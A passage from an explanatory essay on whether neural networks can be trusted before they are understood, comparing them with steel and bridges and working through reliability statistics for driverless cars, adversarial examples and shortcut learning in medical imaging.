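This doesn't refute premise (1), because if people were right to trust even one technology before they could explain it, then explanation isn't always necessary. The missing failures count against the bolder claim that networks will probably turn out fine because steam engines did.

It is harder to defend the claim that people were right to trust these technologies, because many died while engineers learned. The boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865 and killed more than a thousand people. Orville Wright crashed in 1908 while demonstrating his aeroplane to the US Army, killing his passenger. USENIX's *Learning from other fields*, a slide about bridges for computer scientists, states that a quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s failed, though it gives no source. Flying is now much safer. The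 National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal one. But the report credits this to rigorous engineering methods from the past few decades, so a new technology is in the position of the aeroplane in 1908.

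A defender of the precedent can answer that the alternatives to steel also killed people. The Tay Bridge in Scotland, which collapsed in 1879 and killed everyone aboard a train crossing it, was made of cast and wrought iron. If steel was safer than what it replaced, people were right to use it even though it sometimes failed. Extending this argument to neural networks requires evidence that compares them with the drivers and doctors they would replace, and the history of metal can't provide that evidence.

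In 2023 LeCun again defended deep learning, this time as "engineering science" in the tradition of the telescope and the steam engine. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, disputed this history, telling VentureBeat that engineers of that kind had built on natural science that already explained the mechanisms. They can design a dam for a stream or a large river, he said, because theory captures the basic dynamics regardless of the dam's size. He said large language models, by contrast, are bigger than anyone knows how to investigate scientifically.

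This goes too far as a general claim about history, since steam engines came before thermodynamics and steel came before the theory of dislocations. But engineers often did have a theory at the scale that mattered to them. The first practical steam engines, in the early 1700s, drew on the previous century's experiments with air pressure. Victorian bridge builders had the beam equation, which let them apply the results of tests on small bars to an unbuilt bridge.

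Sampling theory can be applied to a neural network without any knowledge of its inner workings. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) states the usual assumption that a network that does well on a randomly chosen test set will have a low average error on the whole distribution the set came from. This holds for any weights, much as the beam equation holds for any crystal structure. But an engineer could use the beam equation to predict how a new shape would behave under a new load, while sampling theory only predicts that the network will do about as well on further cases from the same distribution.

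The two cases also differ in what engineers did not understand. The Victorians did not understand their material, but they had chosen the design they put it into and could calculate how it would behave. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in a 2023 talk quoted by VentureBeat that his company had not built its model but "a process which builds the thing". This suggests that the design of a trained network is not understood either. Premise (2) is true of steel only if "tests, experience and safety margins" includes the theory engineers used to decide where to apply them.

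### Steel and a network, point by point

The blog post *Building Castles in the Air, but With Surprise Physics* (2025) says that developing AI feels more like poking things and noting how they work than like building with documented parameters. It quotes a reader's reply that most classical engineers deal with probabilistic components all the time. The reader is right, and steel was one of those components. Whether premise (3) holds depends on what made steel manageable despite its variation.

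Steel was easier to trust before it was understood partly because it usually responds smoothly to load. Stroot (2023) observes that the thickness a beam needs increases in proportion to its load, so a small error usually makes failure only slightly more likely. A typical image detector is also a continuous function of its input, because it consists mostly of sums, products and cut-offs at zero, but it can be extremely steep. If each layer can at most double the difference between two inputs, 20 layers can multiply it by up to 2²⁰, or about a million. A change too small for a person to notice could therefore move a pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.1, and researchers have produced such changes on purpose. A defender of the comparison could reply that steel's behaviour can also change abruptly, since a plate that bends in September may snap in the cold of January. A detector's average miss rate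 may also rise gradually as the rain gets heavier, even if its score for a single picture changes sharply.

Still, sudden failures in steel depend on relatively few variables, mainly stress, temperature, notches, loading speed, number of loading cycles and composition. Ten values of each would give a million combinations, and a metallurgist could skip most of them. A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel colour image contains three million numbers. Arguably, these are the wrong variables to count, just as nobody counts the atoms in a beam. A tester would instead vary the light, the weather, the distance, and people's clothes and posture. But ship buyers in 1943 weren't testing for the right variables.

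Steel isn't simple either. The University of Cambridge's *What a 20-Year-Old AI Taught Us About Predicting the Impossible* describes a 2001 master's thesis that used a neural network to predict the properties of steel, because steel was too complicated for the available theory. The network predicted badly outside the range of its training data, but its error bars were wide there, which would have warned anyone using it. A defender of the precedent would want a pedestrian detector to behave the same way. But a metallurgist who suspects that cold makes a steel brittle can test a chilled, notched bar and learn something that applies to other bars of the same steel. Nobody has a full list of the things a detector depends on. It might rely partly on pedestrians usually having a pavement behind them, and a tester who never thought of that wouldn't check for it.

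The USENIX slide gives a bridge's safety margin as three to six times the calculated load, followed by the question of what the equivalent is in computing. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent, because a pedestrian detector has no calculated load to which engineers could apply such a multiple. Its developers can lower the score at which the car treats something as a pedestrian, say from 0.5 to 0.2. The car will then brake for some people it would otherwise have hit, but it will also brake for more shadows and lamp posts, and it will still miss a person whose score is 0.01.

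A better reply is to put the safety margin elsewhere in the car's design, such as in its speed. At half the speed, a car needs a quarter of the distance to brake. Driving slowly therefore leaves room for a late detection and gives the camera more pictures of the same person. But the extra distance doesn't help if the detector misses the person in every picture, because the car never brakes.

Neural networks have two advantages over steel. First, steel varied from plate to plate, so buyers had to sample each batch and rely on the supplier's honesty. Cars with the same software all carry the same weights, so a developer who tests one copy has tested them all. Second, the weights don't wear out. Scientific American's *How the Math of Cracks Can Make Planes, Bridges and Dams Safer* advises engineers to inspect parts in use periodically, which is expensive, whereas a network that nobody alters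 will compute the same thing from the same picture in ten years.

Developers instead have to sample the world outside the car. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, raised this problem for ordinary programs, where it is a serious question whether the test inputs represent those the program will meet in use. Streets also change after a network is trained. Electric scooters, for example, were rare on pavements in 2015 and common a few years later. A developer can retrain the network on new pictures, but according to Robohub, current methods of safety assurance assume a certified system will never change. A defender would answer that developers can freeze each version and test it again before release. Car makers can also record the streets where their cars drive.

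The hardest objection for a defender of the steel precedent to answer is that copies of a network fail together. Littlewood explains that engineers developed reliability theory for hardware whose components mostly failed at random, for physical reasons. Software has no physical source of failure, so its faults are design faults, and he concludes that none of the hardware theory is relevant to it. He was writing about programs that people write by hand. A network's faults come largely from its training, but every copy still has the same faults.

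Suppose 100,000 cars each meet one person in a new style of coat. If each car has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of missing that person, the fleet will miss about 10 people, and almost certainly fewer than 30. If instead there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the network they all share can't recognise anyone in such a coat, the expected number of misses is still 10, but the fleet will miss either nobody or all 100,000 people. Real cases lie between these two, because the light and the angle differ between encounters.

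Copies of a neural network share the same faults, but metal structures could share faults too, as Liberty ships did at their hatch corners and Comet airliners did at their windows. A manufacturer can correct every copy of a network with one update, while shipyards had to cut slots in one hull at a time. This advantage helps if somebody notices the first few accidents and traces their cause, but it helps less if the condition that triggers the fault becomes common within days. Adding a second network as a backup may help less than hoped. Littlewood cites experiments showing that different versions of a program for the same job could not be assumed to fail independently, and two networks trained on similar images may well fail on the same ones.

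Premise (3) therefore seems true of common failures, which tests and experience will reveal in networks as they did in steel. It is much more doubtful for rare failures that every copy shares, because engineers would want a safety margin or a theory that covers untested cases to guard against those.

### Drivers and doctors are opaque too

People also have a much older habit of relying on other people, whose workings they can't explain. Patients let surgeons operate on them without asking how the surgeons' brains work. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that trust doesn't require transparency, because humans are fundamentally opaque and we trust them anyway. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many calls for transparent algorithms apply a double standard. A judge or a doctor explains a decision by giving reasons, and nobody asks her to describe her neurons.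 Zerilli and colleagues thought it unreasonable to demand more than that from a machine.

A doctor can give reasons for a decision and a pedestrian detector can't, but the reasons people give are not always the real ones. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and none of them mentioned position when asked why. If a human explanation can be that wrong, it is odd to make explanation the test of whether a machine is fit for use.

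A better objection is that we know a lot about people before we test them. A British driving test takes about 40 minutes, but nobody would accept 40 minutes of good driving as proof that a network is safe. So short a test is reasonable for a person because the examiner can assume that the candidate wants to stay alive and will recognise a child on a tricycle, or a man in a costume, without having practised on either. He only has to check the things that vary between people, such as whether they look in their mirrors. He would learn much less from giving a network the same test, because he couldn't assume the rest.

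Human failures are also familiar. Drivers get tired, drunk and distracted, and governments have passed laws about alcohol, phones and lorry drivers' hours. Anders Sandberg of Oxford told Scientific American that deep networks "can also fail in mysterious ways", and it is hard to write a law against those. But familiar failures are still common, and around 1.2 million people die on the world's roads every year. If a network killed far fewer people, the strangeness of its failures would be a poor reason to keep it off the road. That strangeness matters more while there is little evidence about the network's safety, because people can't use what they know about human drivers to fill the gaps.

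People's mistakes are correlated as well, though less strongly. Fog affects every driver on the motorway, and a generation of doctors can learn the same wrong treatment from the same textbook. But drivers learned to see in different surroundings, so if one fails to notice a person in an odd coat, the next will probably see them. An employer can dismiss a dangerous driver and keep the rest, but a dangerous fault in a network is present in every car that runs it, so the manufacturer may have to stop them all until someone fixes it.

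## What testing alone can prove about rare failures

Black-box testing quickly reveals a pedestrian detector's frequent mistakes. A test record with no mistakes is harder to interpret, because a detector can keep a perfect record for a while whether it misses one person in a thousand or one in a million.

Let p be the probability that the detector misses a person in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the detector has about a 90% chance of a perfect record over 100 encounters, so such a record is almost no evidence that p is lower. The chance falls to about 37% over 1,000 encounters and 5% over 3,000.

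A tester who has watched 3,000 successes can therefore say that a detector with a miss rate of one in a thousand, or worse, would have shown itself with a probability of at least 95%. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that p is below one in a thousand. For other values of p, the tester sets

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and takes logarithms, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is very nearly −p, so

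n ≈ 3/p.

Showing that a detector is ten times more reliable takes ten times as many encounters. A tester who wants 99% confidence needs about 4.6/p encounters. A tester who plans to allow one miss needs about 4.7/p for 95% confidence.

The 95% is the chance that the test will expose a detector that misses one person in a thousand, not the chance that a detector that passes is better than that. If a company tested 100 detectors that each miss one person in a thousand on average, about five would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss, and the company could truthfully report a perfect record for each of them.

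Some engineers object to giving a program a probability of failure at all, because a network with fixed weights either fails on a given picture or doesn't. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, accepts this but points out that nobody knows when the next input that triggers a failure will arrive. The uncertainty comes from what the network will encounter on the street, so the probability of failure, p, depends on the street as much as on the network.

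### A billion hours

For a system that works continuously, engineers count hours instead of uses. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), and the same steps give t ≈ 3/λ. Civil aviation sets the best-known target, which is less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ (a billion) hours of operation. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

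The target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on board. They add that the official figure excluded software faults, but they think it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers quantify the other risks.

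In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, looked for ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took an even harder target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Running several copies at once divides the waiting time by the number of copies. But even with 10,000 copies, the first failure would take a million hours on average to appear, or 114 years, and they thought budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

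Developers also fix the faults they find, so they might hope to measure how fast a program improves and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the line they fitted, each repair left about a quarter of the previous failure probability. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the line drops below that after 23 repairs.

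However, testers have to find the 23rd fault before they can repair it. By the same trend line, it causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second, finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

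Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system too. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total time on test rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In IBM data that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years.

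### Systems that testers can check quickly

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely, if a tester can run through them much faster than they arrive in use. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second. For a system that receives one input an hour, testing to their ten-hour target would still take 32 years on average. At one input a day it would take 1.3 years, and at one a month only 16 days. They doubt that many real systems would benefit, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and somebody has to check the answers.

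A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system comes close to this exception, since it does nothing until something else goes wrong. At Sizewell B, a British reactor, the original requirement allowed the main protection system's software to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant, which also had a simpler backup system, then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough. After the reactor was licensed, engineers ran a long series of realistic test demands, and the results supported the weaker figure with high confidence. Reaching 99% confidence in that figure takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, which a well-funded project can manage.

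For a network that classifies pictures, running the tests takes much less time than preparing them. At a hundredth of a second per picture, one computer can process three billion pictures in about a year, and a thousand computers can do it overnight. But somebody has to find three billion different pictures and label each one. At ten seconds a picture, the labelling alone would take one person more than 4,000 working years.

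In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and wrote that fast computers had made very long simulated tests of ordinary software feasible. They wrote that other doubts therefore mattered more, including whether to trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the person or program that decides if each output is right. They were discouraged to find that requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B's protection system as a whole.

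They also rejected a common reading of their 1993 paper, that no one can ever support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had never set such a limit. How far testing can go depends on the system, the available evidence and how much somebody will pay.

### What a perfect record predicts

A passenger cares less about a confidence level than about whether the system will work today. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from what an observer believes before the test and then updates those beliefs on the results. For an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate, the probability that a system will survive another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

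t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of lasting ten more. It has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without a failure before they could give the system a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

Someone who already has good reasons to expect a system to be reliable can claim better odds, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons and not on the tests. In one of their examples, an engineer can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failing. He essentially has to believe it has those odds before he starts testing.

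The developer's track record might supply such reasons. If all n earlier products from the same method met the target, and the observer began with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, so the new product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

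Software can still be extremely reliable. The American Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argue only that nobody can know a product is this reliable until it has been used a great deal. A telephone company can accept finding out through use, because dropped calls are rarely fatal.

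### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American policy institute RAND, does the same calculation for driverless cars. It starts from the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without an injury would support the same claim about injuries. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015.

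A car only slightly safer than the average human driver would probably fail the 275-million-mile test, which allows no deaths. A car exactly as safe as that driver would pass only 5% of the time, one 20% safer about 9% of the time, and one ten times safer 74% of the time. Testing can therefore confirm a huge improvement fairly quickly, but confirming a modest one takes far longer, because some deaths will occur and the tester has to compare the car's death rate with that of human drivers.

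By the approximation Kalra and Paddock use, a car that is really 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about five billion miles to have an even chance of showing that it is safer, and more than twice as far for an 80% chance. Measuring a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for their fleet of 100 cars.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one writer asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is correct, but a fleet of that size would already be in ordinary use, and its passengers and everyone they drive past would be taking part in the test. Companies such as Waymo now collect much of their evidence from cars in public use. RAND concluded only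 that nobody can finish such a test before letting the public use the cars, though people sometimes make that conclusion sound broader.

The number of test miles needed also depends on which human drivers are the benchmark. The figure of 1.09 includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Leaving them out lowers the human death rate, so a driverless car needs more test miles to show that it is as safe. A fleet that drives only in one city in fine weather is fairly compared only with people who drive there in fine weather.

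### When the assumptions fail

The 3/p rule assumes that the test resembles real use, that the trials are independent, that somebody judges every output correctly and that the network stays the same. Tests rarely meet all four conditions.

Suppose a detector misses one person in 100 on snowy nights and one in 100,000 the rest of the time. If snowy nights make up 0.1% of the encounters in a test, it misses about one person in 50,000 overall. In a northern town where they make up 5% of encounters, it misses about one in 2,000, which is 25 times the rate in the test. A tester could have predicted this by measuring snowy nights separately, if she had thought of them. For software in general, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

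Pictures taken from a video are often not independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 3,000 in less than two minutes, and they may show only a few people. If a test set contains 3,000 pictures of 30 people, and the detector tends to recognise a person in all of their pictures or in none, the tester has closer to 30 trials than 3,000. A perfect score then supports only the claim that the detector misses at most about one person in ten. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, report a belief that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, though they ask for more study. That belief looks optimistic for neighbouring frames of a video.

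Mistakes in judging the outputs also weaken the evidence. If the checker overlooks half of the detector's misses at random, the tester needs 6/p encounters instead of 3/p. The problem is worse if the checker and the detector go wrong on the same pictures. Both the network and the person labelling the picture may miss someone in dark clothes at dusk, and then no amount of testing will reveal the error. On the road, a collision reveals a miss, but most misses probably don't lead to one.

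The assumption that deep learning fits worst is that the network stays the same. When a test finds a failure, the developers naturally want to fix it, but it was the version before the fix that passed the earlier tests. Littlewood explains that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. He says the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free use since the last fix. He and Strigini mention evidence that in some large systems, fixes eventually become as likely to make the program worse as better.

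Repairing a hand-written program may change only a few lines, and programmers can trace which other parts depend on them. But retraining a network can change nearly all its weights at once. Extra pictures of people in wheelchairs may help the detector recognise wheelchairs but make it slightly worse at recognising cyclists.

If a company updates its network every month and its fleet drives 50 million miles a month, the fleet will have driven three billion miles after five years. But no single version will have driven more than 50 million. Even if a version caused no deaths, its record would support a claim of no better than six deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Under Littlewood's conservative rule, the company can never support a stronger claim unless it slows its updates or buys more cars.

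Discarding the whole record every month seems too strict, since successive versions probably agree on most pictures. The developers can run recorded encounters through both versions and look at the cases where the outputs differ. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so

p(new) ≤ p(old) + d,

where d is the probability of a disagreement. If the two versions agree on three million independent encounters, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that d is below one in a million. Most of the old record then carries over, with some loss of confidence from combining the two results.

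An update is supposed to change something, so the old and new versions will sometimes disagree, and somebody has to judge those disagreements. Recordings are also less useful for testing a whole car than for testing a detector. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the car would have met a different scene a second later, and the recording doesn't contain that scene.

### Using what engineers know before the test

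A shorter test can be enough if engineers already have evidence about the system, but that evidence is hard to weigh fairly. An expert who has reviewed how a protection system was built might say, "I'm 99% sure that it fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000", and be unable to say anything more precise. Standard Bayesian methods need a probability for every possible failure rate, so a statistician would have to invent the missing probabilities, and might make them too favourable.

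Bishop and colleagues instead keep the expert's one statement and fill in everything else as pessimistically as it allows. This is the basis of what researchers now call conservative Bayesian inference. If the expert has a confidence of 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, the worst case is that it equals y with probability 1 − x, and that with probability x the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

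y(1 − x) + x.

With y at 0.0005 and x at 0.01, this comes to 0.0105, or about one failure in 95 demands. Almost all of that comes from the 1% of doubt. To claim one failure in 1,000 demands without any testing, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the true rate was below one in 10,000.

A short test helps a great deal. A system that always fails would fail the first demand, so a single success rules it out. The pessimist must now put the 1% on a smaller failure probability, high enough to matter but low enough that the system could have passed the test by luck. After 50 successes, the worst choice is a failure probability of roughly one in 50. The overall failure probability drops to 0.000573, or about one failure in 1,750 demands. Someone who began by thinking every failure probability equally likely would need about 1,700 successes to reach the same figure.

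Those 50 demands can replace 1,700 only if the expert was right to be 99% sure. If he should have been only 90% sure, the same calculation gives about one failure in 780 demands. Bishop and colleagues concede that people are very poor at estimating the extremes of a probability distribution. Even specialists with a great deal of evidence may not agree on a number, as happened with Sizewell B.

Another limit is that even endless success can't push the result below y, because the pessimist puts 99% of the belief exactly at y. Bishop and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the expert assign some probability to the system having no faults. This may be reasonable for a very simple program backed by a mathematical proof, but hardly anyone would give a pedestrian detector a serious chance of being faultless.

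Zhao and colleagues adapt the method to neural networks. They divide a network's error into three parts. The first comes from pictures that people would disagree about how to label, and no training can remove it. The second comes from the limits of the chosen design, and the third from training that did not find the best weights for that design. Good development reduces the last two. They hope that evidence about the data, the design, the training and the network's response to small disturbances will justify some initial confidence, which failure-free use then increases. They also describe starting a system under restrictions and relaxing these as the evidence grows, which suits a car better than a single decision to approve or reject it.

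Their calculation assumes a fixed network in unchanging conditions, though they point to a later extension for changing failure probabilities that might cover updates. The larger gap is at the start, because knowing that a network was trained carefully is far from enough to be 99% sure that it misses fewer than one person in 2,000.

### Testing around each picture

Some of the same researchers have tried to fill this gap by learning more from each test picture. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine two kinds of information: how often each kind of input occurs in use, and how well the network copes with slight changes to an input. The idea is to consider small regions of possible pictures, each so small that every picture in it should get the same label. A tester estimates the fraction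 u of pictures in a region that the network gets wrong, and the probability w that a picture in real use will come from that region. The probability of an error on the next picture is then

p = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

A network's overall failure rate depends on how often it fails on each kind of picture and how often the car meets that kind. Frequent failures on pictures that almost never occur can therefore add less to the total than a much lower error rate on pictures the car meets every minute.

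Much earlier work on small disturbances asked whether *any* slight change to a picture could fool the network. Dong and colleagues argue that it is more useful to measure the proportion of changes that fool it, because hardly any network will resist every possible change and every practical use accepts some risk. They seem right when the disturbances come from rain or a dirty lens, but an attacker who can choose the disturbance needs only one that works.

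The method could also make labelling cheaper, because once somebody has labelled a picture, the tester can generate thousands of slight variations that keep the same label. But they all show the same person in the same coat. The tester can use them to find out whether small changes to pictures already in the collection make the detector fail, but not whether it will miss somebody who looks unlike anyone in the collection.

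The probabilities w are also hard to estimate. There are far more regions than anyone could list, so testers must use a sample. Dong and colleagues, who tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, count these problems among the inherent difficulties of assessing such networks. For rare failures, the regions that matter most may be those from which the tester has few or no pictures, so w and u are least certain there.

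## Laboratory experiments on how neural networks fail

The statistics of testing hold only if the test resembles real use. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, saw that even a small difference between the two can make a network fail. He had built a network that steered a vehicle using pictures from a camera. It learned from a few minutes of human driving, during which a computer paired each picture with the driver's steering direction. After training on two miles of a four-lane highway, the network drove about four miles by itself. Then the road crossed a bridge, and the vehicle swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

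Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, traced the swerve to the network's reliance on roadside grass. Along the training stretch, grass on the left side of the road appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the picture. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good guide to steering. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass. Pomerleau also tested the network on 180 recorded pictures. Its average steering error on the 32 that showed a guardrail on the left was more than double its average for the whole set.

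He first tried a common remedy, adding random speckle to the training pictures so that the network couldn't depend on their quirks. This made the steering worse because the speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible, so the network relied on the grass even more. He then wrote software that added or recoloured whole patches of the training pictures, mostly near the upper corners, to imitate passing cars and disappearing grass. The retrained network steered about as well with guardrails as without them. It crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles, a record at the time, until a change in the road's width disrupted its steering.

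Pomerleau doubted that a longer training drive would have worked as well. If using the grass lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of 999 ordinary pictures and raises it by 20 on one picture of a bridge, the total loss still falls by about 80. Training will therefore favour using the grass, even though the training pictures include a bridge.

### Small changes that flip an answer

Pomerleau came across his failure by accident, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for failures deliberately. They took a picture x that a network f classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

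minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. Nobody can usually solve this exactly, so they approximated it with a method much like training, except that it adjusted the pixels instead of the weights.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that slight changes to a picture could make a network misclassify it. The researchers found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They altered a random selection of pictures so that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labeled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital picture, and people could hardly see the difference. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples.

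Random noise is a poor way to find the small distortions that make a network fail. Szegedy and colleagues made a small network misread every handwritten digit by adding distortions of about 0.06 that were designed to fool it. When they added random noise about 16 times as large, the digits became hardly readable, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly. A tester who used only random noise would have thought the network very robust.

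The same altered picture can also fool a second network. Changes designed to fool one digit-reading network caused errors in a smaller one 20% of the time, and changes designed to fool the smaller one caused errors in the larger one 7% of the time. Larger random changes fooled neither network. A backup network would therefore have caught most of these errors, but it would have shared more of them than expected by chance.

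Neural networks can also mistake patterns that mean nothing to people for familiar objects. In 2014, Jeff Clune's team at the University of Wyoming made such patterns and found that networks classified wiggly lines as a starfish and black-and-yellow stripes as a school bus, according to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*

Adversarial examples reveal little about how often a pedestrian detector will miss people in ordinary traffic, where nobody is deliberately altering what it sees. They matter more for deliberate attacks, and an attacker doesn't need access to the camera. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) cites an experiment in which four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a network read it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign.

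The main defence is adversarial training, in which the training program attacks the network as it learns and teaches it the right answer for the altered pictures. In mathematical terms, it chooses the weights w that give the lowest value of

average over pictures of [ max L(x + r; w) for changes r no larger than ε ].

The inner part of adversarial training finds the most harmful change to an input within a size limit ε, and the outer part adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error that change causes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reported that nobody had yet built a network that resisted such changes while keeping the best accuracy on ordinary pictures.

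*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks, which resist attacks far better than undefended ones but can still be fooled. The most studied test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Undefended networks get almost nothing right under such an attack. The most robust network in the comparison classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.3% under attack, so the attack caused about 18 more errors per 100 pictures. The 98 networks on this test averaged 53% under attack. On ImageNet, a set of larger and more varied photographs, 30 defended networks averaged 73% on unaltered pictures and 47% under attack, even though the attacker could make changes only half as large. The newest networks in the comparison date from 2024, so it may miss recent progress.

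The defence also makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. On average, the CIFAR-10 networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, making roughly 12 mistakes in 100 unaltered pictures instead of 5. Bunzel had to use similar designs for more than half of these networks, but the exact matches give almost the same gap, 7.9 points. Most cars are never attacked, so a car maker who chose such a network would get some protection from saboteurs but more mistakes in ordinary driving.

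Researchers have often overestimated their defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of this research, reports that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks with a stronger set of attacks, many were more than ten percentage points less robust than their developers had reported. Dai and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 networks and found that, in the worst case, accuracy fell below random guessing. A score of 75% under attack therefore measures resistance to one kind of change to the input, at one size.

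### Incidental cues

A driver could see the grass and might have guessed that it mattered, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a cue in chest X-rays that a doctor would have no reason to look for.

Researchers used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the first two and measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher for pneumonia than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the NIH and Mount Sinai, and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

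Pneumonia was present in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only about 1% of those from the NIH. Scoring every Mount Sinai X-ray higher than every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network could have done something similar, because another network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two places. Its clues included the labels that mark the patient's left or right side. Such clues also work on new patients from the same hospitals, so the standard test on held-back patients could not expose the problem.

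When the network was tested on patients from a single hospital, where recognizing the hospital could not help tell them apart, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as within either of its own hospitals, and the 0.931 was misleading. A hospital in another city that bought the network because of that score would have been disappointed, even if the network read lungs no worse there.

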